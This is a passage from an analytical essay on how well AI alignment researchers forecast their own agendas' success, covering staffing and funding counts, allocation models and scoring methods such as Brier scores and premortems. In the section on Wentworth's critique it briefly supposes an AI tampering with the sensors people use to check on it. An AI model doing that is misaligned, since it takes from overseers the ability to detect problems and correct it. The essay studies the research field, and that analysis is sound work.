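Buehler and colleagues found that people tend to blame their missed predictions on outside causes, so these explanations deserve some scepticism. Leike's has the best support, since several other people confirmed it. Wentworth's doesn't fully explain the plan's progress, because his own image editor also failed, as he admits. Even if outsiders are to blame, a forecast that a plan will work in time has to include the chance that they won't cooperate.

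### Who publishes odds and retrospectives

These cases are not a fair sample of alignment agendas. Few leaders publish odds, and the ones who do may be unusually confident. Suppose 40 people lead agendas, and half of them privately give their own agenda better than even odds of working. If 30% of the confident leaders and 5% of the others publish their odds, readers will see six confident estimates and one lower one, and could easily conclude that nearly all the leaders are confident. Leaders with low odds do sometimes publish them, as Christiano did with his 10%, particularly if they are used to thinking in probabilities.

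Leaders who write retrospectives may also be better than average at noticing their own failures, in which case forecasts for other agendas would be worse than these. Wentworth reported his missed target and called a project a major mistake when he could have kept quiet about both. A reader who praised his 2022 update wrote that regular reflections of this kind from someone optimistic about their own approach had been "sorely lacking".

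Failure can also keep researchers from publishing a retrospective. OpenAI's superalignment team never published a review of its forecasts, and most of what we know about its end comes from Leike's posts and from journalists. An agenda that runs out of money or loses its leader may leave even less of a record. But an agenda that achieves a technical goal may become ordinary engineering, as training on people's preferences did, and then people may not count its success as an alignment forecast that came true.

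More results are due soon. OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027, Amodei's target is the end of that year on the more generous reading, and ARC may find out by August whether its bet has failed.

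## Whether these beliefs distort how people and money are divided

Researchers and funders have to choose between agendas years before anyone can check forecasts of which ones will work. If people overrate their own agendas, some agendas could end up with too many staff and others with too few. But the damage depends more on whether the errors favour some agendas over others than on how large the errors are.

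### When inflated estimates matter

Suppose 20 researchers can divide themselves between two equally good agendas, at most one of which can solve alignment. An agenda with $n$ people has a success chance of

$$P(n) = 0.2\,(1 - e^{-0.1n}).$$

With ten people on each, both agendas have a 12.6% chance, so the field's chance is 25.3%.

To see why this is the best split, imagine moving one person from the first agenda to the second. The field loses what that person added to the first and gains what they add to the second. If the gain is larger, the move is worth making, and so is the next one, until the last person on each agenda adds the same amount. In economic terms, the *marginal returns* must be equal. If the agendas have ceilings of $p_1$ and $p_2$ instead of 0.2, the marginal return on each is $0.1\,p_i e^{-0.1n_i}$. Setting the two equal gives

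$$p_1 e^{-0.1n_1} = p_2 e^{-0.1n_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_1 - n_2 = 10 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

The split that looks best depends only on the ratio of the two estimated ceilings. If everyone doubles both estimates, the ratio is still 1 and the split that looks best is still ten researchers on each agenda. A field could therefore be far too hopeful about all its agendas and still divide its researchers perfectly.

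Overrating one agenda relative to the other does change how the field is divided between them. The last column below shows how many researchers an evenly divided field could lose before it did as badly as the skewed one.

| How far people overrate one agenda relative to the other | Split that looks best | Field's true chance | Equivalent loss of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 and 10 | 25.3% | 0 |
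| Twofold | 13.5 and 6.5 | 24.4% | 1 |
| Fivefold | 18 and 2 | 20.3% | 6 |
| More than 7.4-fold | 20 and 0 | 17.3% | 9 |

A twofold error does little harm because the first few people who move are almost as useful on one agenda as on the other, but a fivefold error wastes the work of nearly a third of the field.

Who makes the decision also matters. Imagine a panel of ten reviewers, seven from the first agenda and three from the second, who each estimate their own agenda's ceiling at twice its true value. Their average estimates of the two ceilings are 34% and 26%. If they divide the researchers accordingly, about 11 join the first agenda and 9 the second, and the field's chance of success is 25.2%, almost the best possible. Opposite biases largely cancel out when both agendas have people on the panel. An agenda with nobody on the panel is at greater risk of getting too few researchers.

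The model leaves out at least three things. First, both agendas might work in the same scenarios. Favouritism would then help, because putting everyone on one agenda would give a 17.3% chance of success and an even split only 12.6%. Second, work on one agenda might help the other. If half of each person's work also counted towards the other agenda, the 18–2 split would give 30.3% and the even split 31.1%, so the fivefold error would lower the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Third, people differ in their skills. Someone who is excellent at proving theorems may be of little use at training models, so a lopsided split may be the best use of the people available.

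### How beliefs about an agenda affect decisions

Researchers often choose their own work, even inside companies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If they overrate what they already do, they will mostly keep doing it, which preserves the current split of researchers between approaches.

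Leaders can do more to change the split, because they recruit. In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and computing needs. A leader who persuades people to join may therefore also bring in more money. Resolution's stated aim is either to speed up progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so it did not need to promise success to get the grant.

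A few early believers can have an outsized effect on whether a research agenda grows. Timaeus, a group that studies how structures form inside neural networks during training, began as a planned six-month project. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus got $143,000 in August 2023 from a few people who had been given budgets to spend as they saw fit by Manifund, a funding platform. Timaeus received $455,000 from another fund that autumn and $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025, then merged into Resolution in 2026. If those first few people had been sceptical, the agenda might have stayed a six-month project.

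Many people who award grants also have research agendas of their own. Hubinger was one of Timaeus's first backers. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 15 part-time evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Soares, for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Max Harms, who researches *corrigibility* (AI that accepts correction and shutdown), manages a smaller fund for work on that topic. The people best able to judge a technical proposal usually work on something related, so a fund that excluded them all would probably make worse decisions.

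It is not clear that these reviewers favour their own agendas. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) credits Hubinger with helping to fund Timaeus, Apollo Research and a newsletter about China, none of which was his own project. But Manifund chose these grants as its greatest successes, so they may not be typical.

Funders find it easier to deal with financial interests than with a reviewer's belief in an agenda, because a rule can't remove a belief. In October 2026, for example, Coefficient said that by default it and its main donors would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, so that its policy grants stay independent.

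Companies that fund their own safety teams have even less outside work to compare them with, since nobody requires an in-house proposal to compete with one from a university. However, a team's confidence doesn't guarantee it resources, as OpenAI's superalignment team found.

### Where the people are

Arb Research's 2025 review has the most detailed public count of researchers by agenda. This table gives a selection. "Outputs" are the papers and posts the review lists for each agenda.

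| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models based on their outputs | More than 500 | 18 |
| Attacking models to find faults | 100 or more | 57 |
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more | 34 |
| Filters and monitors around a model in use | 100 or more | 6 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 | 44 |
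| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI | 2–20 | 4 |
| Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| ARC's explanations of networks | 1–10 | 5 |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |

These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and counted some people under several agendas, so adding up the rows would overstate the size of the field. It also admits that its entries mostly cover work that people can already write papers about.

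The field divides differently by output than by staff. The review lists about 770 outputs by agenda, including some repeats. By my count, about a quarter are on interpretability, another quarter are on evaluations and attacks, and only 8% are on theory. The more than 100 people who build filters and monitors have six outputs, whereas natural abstractions has ten outputs and at most ten staff. Companies may have little reason to publish their safeguards, and theorists mostly produce papers.

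*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts by organisation instead. It estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. In its table, organisations labelled as interpretability employ about 120 people, those that do evaluations employ 100, and active groups in agent foundations and theory employ only 12. The interpretability figure includes all 40 people counted at Anthropic, although many of them work on other things.

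The two counts differ on the size of the field. Arb Research counts more than 500 people working on adjusting models alone, while the other count is only about 600 for the whole field, including 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. They probably differ mainly because Arb Research includes company staff who make models follow instructions as part of building a product. Whether the field is lopsided therefore depends partly on whether this work counts as alignment. The smaller count may also be too low. One reader noticed that its estimates for past years kept rising as its author found more people, and suggested the true number could be 50–100% higher.

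By both counts, very few people work on theory, but neither count shows that this is too few. By the rule of marginal returns, a small agenda is understaffed only if one more researcher would add more there than elsewhere.

### Where the money goes

Nobody publishes a full breakdown of funding by agenda. Arb Research doesn't collate funding figures, and public grant databases have large gaps. According to Manifund, as of November 2026 Coefficient's own database did not include the $160 million for Resolution or more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

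The available figures suggest that the split in funding can change quickly. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-checking page, cites an analysis that found $28 million of recorded technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024. About 68% of that, or $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The Resolution and Redwood grants together are more than eight times that $28 million, so the 2024 grants would be a poor guide to where money is going now.

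Funding decisions are also highly concentrated. In Manifund's table of funders, Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the money donated in 2025 and just over half of the money expected in 2026. These shares are approximate because Coefficient's figures include some work on other catastrophic risks and some grants appear twice. In the two-agenda example, the panel members' opposite biases largely cancelled out, but a single large funder has less of this protection. If its staff consistently overrate one agenda, smaller donors can only partly compensate.

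However, the number of large funders is growing. Manifund expects Longview Philanthropy to donate $200 million in 2026, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation to donate $250 million, up from nothing. Other organisations try to avoid relying on one donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters.

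### Why people crowd into some agendas

In December 2024 Wentworth offered a harsh explanation of how the field divides its people. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most researchers to a drunk who looks under a streetlight for keys he lost in the park, because he can see there. In this view, they work on easy problems, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field does this and explains it mainly by selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on getting models to reveal what they know, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this repeats across the field, it fills with people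 like Bob, even if Alice's problem was more important.

A second explanation is that people avoid hard problems without noticing. Wentworth's third character, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so nobody could detect the problem. She sees no way to begin, turns back to something easier, and justifies the switch afterwards. She might say that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the hard part.

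Wentworth also blames recruitment. He thinks the field recruits too many fairly typical science and engineering students from university clubs, while the hardest problems need roughly the skills of a "physics postdoc". Recruits with less training choose problems they can make progress on.

A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that some of his claims, such as those about trainees' technical backgrounds, are wrong. The reviewer thought most of the post was a complaint that other researchers don't share Wentworth's taste for methods from physics. Another reviewer found the post's account of avoidance insightful, but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

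Both sides can be partly right about tractability, because it is a good reason for the first few people to join an agenda but a much weaker one for the hundredth. Suppose an easy agenda has a ceiling of only 5% but gets most of the way there with a few people ($k = 0.3$), while a hard agenda has a ceiling of 30% but progresses slowly ($k = 0.02$). The first researcher adds 1.3 percentage points on the easy agenda and 0.6 on the hard one, so it makes sense to start with the easy one. With 20 researchers, though, the best split is 4 on the easy agenda and 16 on the hard one, which gives an 11.7% chance of success, compared with 5% if all 20 choose the easy agenda.

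Some evidence suggests that corrigibility, a hard problem, gets little attention. Arb Research lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values but only 6 that could help with corrigibility. The staffing estimates for five of those six add up to between 13 and 45 people. Many people are willing to work on corrigibility. More than 100 applied to the first round of the fund that Harms manages, which gave eight of them a total of $132,000.

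Wentworth predicted that the field would keep rewarding easy work. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, its largest for AI safety, is harder to fit with that prediction, because Coefficient describes the work as "rigorous alignment research". But Irving has worked on debate, Bob's topic in the postmortem, so Wentworth could see the grant as an expensive example of what he predicted.

Company incentives explain some of the concentration more simply. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, so companies would employ many of the people in the largest row of the table even if nobody feared a catastrophe. The need to make money also raises doubts about whether companies' approaches to alignment are suited to averting catastrophe, according to an essay in the online publication Reboot. Wentworth suspects that companies also choose convenient theories. A chief executive who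 wants to race to build AI will adopt the view of an expert who leaves some room for racing over that of one who says racing is incompatible with alignment. Companies do fund some outside work, however. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a UK government programme that has pooled more than £27 million for alignment research.

Pessimism may also distort how people and money are divided. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a reader who thinks theory is essential to alignment pointed out that MIRI had pioneered this kind of research. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. If they were wrong, leaders' loss of faith in their own agenda distorted the field more than other leaders' overconfidence did.

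### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers' overconfidence in their own agendas can't explain this pattern by itself. If theorists and interpretability researchers are equally overconfident, their errors cancel out and wouldn't make one group many times larger than the other. To have that effect, overconfidence would have to be stronger in the large agendas, or attract more recruits and money to them.

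Comparing insiders' and outsiders' ratings in the six-question survey outlined earlier could test whether overconfidence causes the crowding. If insiders' ratings of their own work exceed outsiders' by the same factor in large and small agendas, overconfidence is probably not the cause. If the gap is much larger in crowded agendas, overconfidence might be the cause, but insiders might also know things that outsiders don't.

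Funds that use many evaluators could test this more directly with records they may already have. They could compare the scores each evaluator gave to proposals close to their own agenda with the scores other evaluators gave the same proposals. A consistent gap would show either favouritism or better knowledge, and the funded projects' later results would help to distinguish the two.

If Wentworth's selection story is right, by contrast, people would leave hard agendas after a few months without results, even when they still think the problem is important. Training programmes could test this by asking participants why they changed topic and whether their view of the old topic had changed. If most had decided that it was unimportant, Alice, the example in Wentworth's story, would be the wrong model. If people leave to avoid difficulty, newcomers with a strong background in physics would stay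 with the hard problems more often than other newcomers who were equally interested at the start.

If company incentives are the main cause of how people and money are divided, researchers who leave for a non-profit would probably move towards less commercial topics even if their beliefs stay the same. The staffing figures already partly support this explanation. Companies fund most of the work on adjusting models and building safeguards, which have the most obvious commercial uses. The small theoretical agendas rely mainly on philanthropists and governments.

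The supply of trainees would be the most likely cause if the number of people on an agenda closely tracked the number of mentors offering projects in it. A programme could test this by adding mentors in a neglected area. If good applicants filled the new places and stayed in the area, a shortage of mentors had been holding it back.

Wentworth's postmortem could itself reflect optimism about his own agenda. He works on a small theoretical agenda and concluded that the field neglects the kind of work he does. AE Studio reached a similar conclusion about its own work after its survey. This doesn't make him wrong, but his conclusion would be more convincing from someone whose own agenda would lose staff if the field acted on it.

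### Whether alignment takes too much from other work

The two-agenda model assumes that all 20 researchers will work on alignment, an assumption Großmann questions. If alignment cannot be precisely defined or guaranteed, and would not be enough to make society safe, waiting for a solution could delay measures that people need now. Großmann wants resources to go into reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient. For example, developers and public bodies should be ready to act together if AI agents flood a government office with applications.

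Overestimating every alignment agenda's odds equally doesn't affect the split between them, but it does draw people away from all other work. Suppose 30 people can choose between two alignment agendas and a resilience programme, all with the same return function, and only one of the three can turn out to prevent a catastrophe. The best split is ten people on each, which gives a 37.9% chance of success. If everyone overestimates the odds of both alignment agendas by a factor of two, about 12 people join each agenda and only 5 work on resilience, and the chance of success falls to 36.6%.

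Even so, the argument that alignment is insufficient gives no reason to spend less on it. Suppose a good outcome requires both aligned AI and resilient institutions, which have independent chances of 20% and 50%. The overall chance is then 10%. An extra percentage point on alignment raises it to 10.5%, while an extra point on resilience raises it only to 10.2%. When both are necessary, an extra point on the less likely one helps more. Großmann's claim that alignment can't be solved is a better reason to move resources, because it suggests that each extra point would take a lot of money and work. But a method can make catastrophe much less likely without guaranteeing safety.

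Großmann also accepts that alignment research has value and should complement political and institutional work. The disagreement is therefore about where the next person or dollar would do the most good, and a proof that perfect alignment is impossible cannot settle that question.

The field is already less focused on technical work than the criticism might suggest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, which is growing faster, at about 30% a year compared with 21%. Leaders surveyed in 2026 also ranked technical safety low among the areas that most needed more resources. Many alignment researchers could not easily switch to reforming institutions. AI companies have far more people and money to redirect. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than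 5% of the workforce at each of the five large developers it compared.

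## Ways to make research forecasts more accurate, and whether they work

Alignment researchers can practise forecasting the smaller steps towards a full solution to alignment, though not the full solution itself. Medical researchers, social scientists and charitable funders have scored many thousands of forecasts about their projects, and their results show which methods alignment researchers might copy.

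### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose an agenda's leader names five milestones for the coming year and gives each an 80% chance. Two of them happen. With $p_i$ for each probability and $y_i$ for each result (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't), the Brier score from the NeurIPS survey is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Each milestone that happened costs the leader $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$, and each one that didn't costs $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. The score is therefore

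$$\frac{2 \times 0.04 + 3 \times 0.64}{5} = 0.40.$$

Lower is better. Saying 50% for all five would have scored 0.25, and saying 40% would have scored 0.24.

When a forecaster gives every event the same probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of them happen, the score splits into two parts:

$$f(1-f) + (p-f)^2 = 0.24 + 0.16.$$

The 0.16 comes from poor calibration, and the leader could have avoided it by saying 40% for every milestone. To reduce the other 0.24, the leader would have to tell the likely milestones from the unlikely ones, a skill called *resolution*. Giving 70% to the two that happened and 20% to the other three would have scored 0.06.

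Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration. If the milestones were independent and the leader's 80% forecasts were right, two or fewer would happen about 6% of the time. If each milestone's chance were only 60%, four or five would still happen about a third of the time, and the leader would look well calibrated.

### Milestones forecast by project leaders

Some of the best evidence on whether research leaders can forecast their own milestones comes from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probabilities of three events in their own trial, and 740 replied.

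| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main result favours the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| The trial closes by the planned date | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The leaders were worst at forecasting their schedules. They would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time, and 0.14 by using the 27.3% rate at which similar trials close on time. They were better at forecasting the science. When one trial succeeded and another did not, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about 76% of the time.

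The scoring was strict, since a trial that recruited 99% of its patients or closed a day late counted as a miss. Only a sixth of the leaders replied, and they may not be typical. Even so, the gap on schedules is so large that near misses probably don't explain it, and alignment agendas depend heavily on finishing in time. An agenda's leader should probably base any forecast about time or hiring on the record of similar projects. The trial leaders could have looked up such a record, but alignment researchers would first have to compile one.

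### Funders who score their forecasts

Coefficient Giving has asked its staff for forecasts about grants since it was called Open Philanthropy. The process has four steps:

1. The person investigating a grant writes predictions into the proposal, each with a probability and a date.
2. After approval, the predictions go into a database.
3. When the date passes or the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator marks each prediction true or false.
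4. A dashboard shows each person how often their predictions came true at each level of confidence.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them, with an average Brier score of 0.217. The staff were fairly well calibrated, except that events they rated above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, and that group contained just eight scored predictions. When a reader of the forum version, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, suspected overconfidence across the whole range, Prieto fitted a line to the results and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, where perfect calibration would give 1. This suggests that the staff were mildly overconfident in general.

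The score also shows that the staff weren't good at telling which predictions would come true, though they knew roughly how often they would be right. About half of the predicted events happened, so someone with no information could have scored 0.25. The staff's resolution improved on that score by 0.037, and their calibration errors worsened it by about 0.004. Prieto adds that they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that more effort might not be worth the time.

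GiveWell, which recommends global health grants, found a similar pattern when it scored 198 of the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that events GiveWell's researchers thought likely happened slightly less often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. For example, events they gave a 10–20% chance, or 17% on average, happened 25% of the time. The researchers were also too optimistic about timelines, including those for their own work. GiveWell couldn't score one forecast because it depended on an analysis that GiveWell had meant to update by April 2023 but hadn't.

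Both funders were much better calibrated than the trial leaders. This might be because they were forecasting other people's work, but they also chose which questions to answer and judged the answers themselves. Neither funder compared staff who scored their forecasts with staff who didn't, so nobody knows whether the scoring helped. Prieto's figures pool all the funder's causes, so they don't show how well it forecasts alignment grants. Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting in March 2026, but says its grant-makers still often make these predictions.

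### Finding the step that will fail

Wentworth accuses the field of working on whatever is easiest. A planning method from machine learning, which treats research as a *stochastic decision process* (a series of choices with uncertain results), recommends nearly the opposite. The team lists the steps that must all succeed, and estimates each step's chance of success $p$ and the time $t$ it will take. If failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during a step, the step's failure rate is

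$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}.$$

The team then starts with the highest rate, so that if the project is going to fail, it fails early.

Suppose an agenda needs a theoretical result, which would take 3 months and has a 50% chance of success, and a piece of engineering, which would take 24 months and has a 90% chance. The theory should come first because its failure rate is higher (0.23 per month, compared with 0.004 for the engineering). Even if the team discovered failures only at the end of each step, it would spend an average of $3 + 0.5 \times 24 = 15$ months on the project, compared with $24 + 0.9 \times 3 \approx 27$ months if it started with the engineering.

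Before committing to any step, the team looks for an easy way to test whether it can work. One way is to fake the hardest stage. For example, an interpretability team could give its tool the correct answer for that stage and check whether the later stages then produce anything useful. If they don't, solving the hardest stage would not have helped.

One researcher who adopted this method went from little progress in more than a year to finishing a project every four months on average, though other changes contributed. This single case is evidence about productivity, not forecasting. The researcher could estimate probabilities only roughly and, even after practice, misjudged completion times by about 30%. The method helps forecasting mainly by producing clear results sooner. But a failed attempt may rule out only one version of an idea, so a team that wants to drop a whole approach also needs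 to understand why the attempt failed.

A *premortem* is another way of looking for weak steps. Before starting, everyone on the team imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. The team then revises the plan. *The premortem*, another chapter of Jason Collins's book, explains that a 1989 experiment found that this produced about 30% more reasons, but did not assess whether they were any good. People often cite the experiment as showing that premortems make them 30% better at identifying correct reasons. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it. Lower confidence isn't always more accurate, as the thesis students' worst-case dates showed. Veinott (2020), who has run several of these studies, says that few controlled, randomised experiments have tested any method of evaluating plans.

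A critic from a rival agenda may find problems that the team would miss. The critic could name the step most likely to fail and give odds for each milestone. If a rival had given each of the five milestones in the earlier example a 20% chance, the rival would have scored 0.28, better than the leader's 0.40. The average of their two forecasts, 50%, would have scored 0.25. Averaging won't always beat both forecasters, but it helps most when they err in opposite directions. Buehler and colleagues found that people forecasting their own tasks and outside observers tend to err this way.

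### Planning a puzzle without touching it

Raymond Arnold, who designs exercises in planning and reasoning, has used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around, to test people's confidence in complete plans. Players normally experiment as they go. In Arnold's exercise, described in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, they must write out a full solution before making a move, give each step a probability, and aim to get it right the first time.

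Arnold ran the exercise with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All three plans failed. Each researcher then made two more plans based on new assumptions, again gave those assumptions about 70%, and failed both times. If 70% had been right and the attempts were independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

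There is some logic in their reasoning, because the game's designers made every level solvable. But suppose a player first gives an assumption a 10% chance, and thinks that if it is false there is an even chance of another solution they haven't spotted. Learning that the level has a solution raises the assumption's chance only to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 18\%.$$

To reach 70%, the player would have to put the chance of a solution they haven't seen below 5%. Alignment may not have a solution, so "it must be true or we're doomed" is an even worse reason to believe an assumption in alignment than in the game.

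A later group, which included more experienced and pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of success, and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were. These were informal sessions with a handful of people whom Arnold didn't choose at random.

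Critics of the exercise think it tests the wrong skill, because scientists rarely plan everything in advance. They try things, learn from mistakes and change direction. Demanding a complete plan that works the first time could make people abandon good ideas too early. Several people who tried the exercise at another workshop said they would never approach a research question that way. The reply is that experimenting is sometimes too expensive, and that a failed attempt to align a superhuman AI might be the last. Methods that work on weaker systems may not keep working on stronger ones.

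Arnold accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A puzzle is more deliberately misleading than most of nature, but it is also smaller and clearer than a research problem, and players can tell when they have solved it. The exercise seems most relevant to the parts of an agenda that nobody can test yet. A team comparing detectors on today's models can experiment as freely as an ordinary player, but forecasting that those detectors will still work on a much more capable AI is closer to planning a solution without touching the game.

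### Training and yearly reviews

Practice at forecasting doesn't necessarily improve forecasts on the questions that matter. Arnold became good at a general calibration game within a couple of hours, but was still poorly calibrated on personally important questions. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised experiment with 148 cancer specialists. Some of the specialists were trained by predicting the results of five recently completed trials and being told how they had done. All of them then forecast the results of trials that were still running. The trained specialists scored 0.21 and the others 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

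Five practice questions may be too few. However, both groups beat 0.25, which the trial leaders studied by Benjamin and colleagues did not do when forecasting their own main results. The two studies covered different trials, so this only hints that informed outsiders forecast better than the people in charge.

A yearly public review gives a leader longer-term feedback. The leader copies out last year's forecasts unchanged, scores each one, explains the misses and makes new forecasts. Wentworth and Byrnes have both published regular reviews of their agendas, in which they admitted missed targets or serious flaws. GiveWell said in 2024 that it would analyse its forecasts every year.

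Reviewing past forecasts may have helped Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports having early on predicted progress that was too slow, after giving too much weight to a return to an older, slower trend and misreading how benchmark scores rise. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. This is one forecaster's account, and AI progress provides far more results to learn from than a theoretical agenda does.

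Readers can learn from leaders' reviews of their forecasts even if the leaders themselves don't. If 40% of the events a leader rates at 80% have come true over many forecasts, a funder can treat that leader's next 80% forecast as about 40%. This correction is more specific than shrinking every estimate towards the mean, because it uses the leader's own record.

### Asking outsiders

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study and collect forecasts before anyone knows the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, which had received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with available results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the results quite well.

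Academics were slightly more accurate forecasters than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. So researchers who want outsiders to estimate their agenda's chances needn't ask only specialists, and shouldn't give extra weight to the most confident forecasters. A small group of forecasters did consistently well, but the organisers could identify them only by keeping records.

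Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reached a gloomier conclusion from five studies in which 640 professionals predicted the results of experiments. The professionals did no better than simple rules such as "interventions have no effect", and often did worse. The two findings are compatible because averaging many forecasts removes much of the random error in each, so a crowd can rank projects well even if its members are poor forecasters, though averaging doesn't remove optimism that they all share.

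Forecasters have also had some success at predicting which published findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which experts traded in prediction markets on whether repeating a study would give the same result. The market prices predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of 103 findings. A simple average of survey answers correlated with the results almost as strongly, so researchers working on an alignment agenda could use a questionnaire instead of a market.

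Outsiders did worse on a task closer to alignment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts in language technology pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in tests. Alignment was one of the five topics. Panels of five experts, deciding by majority vote, chose correctly for 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. Guessing would score at least that high about 4% of the time, but the model also got 77% right on a larger set of 1,585 pairs.

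The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues had picked difficult pairs. Still, a rival researcher's quick opinion may be very weak evidence of whether a method will work.

Newer models can forecast some experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the results and half to make them worse. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would improve or worsen the score, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five underestimated the size of large changes.

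The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. On average, a model's forecast for a change it had proposed was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than the other models' forecasts. That makes them attractive as cheap outside forecasters for an agenda's next experiment, since the NeurIPS authors were plainly not impartial about their own work. However, a model's skill varied greatly from one task to another, and the tasks were short and had a clear numerical score, whereas choosing between alignment agendas is a much vaguer problem.

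In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions about the world. These AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, but experts expect them to improve gradually. Research agendas depend on conditional questions, such as how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if a method worked.

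Outsiders have been especially bad at predicting AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "in six months" as "in 6 to 18 months" would have been pretty accurate.

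Some of the misses were very large. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

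These results are a reason not to always trust the outside view. The insiders, who were company leaders, were the most optimistic group and the most accurate. But they were forecasting something with steady, measurable trends, which alignment agendas mostly lack. An outsider who underestimates AI progress will also overestimate how long a ten-year research plan has to succeed, and may overrate the agenda even while being sceptical about the research.

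### Milestones and final success

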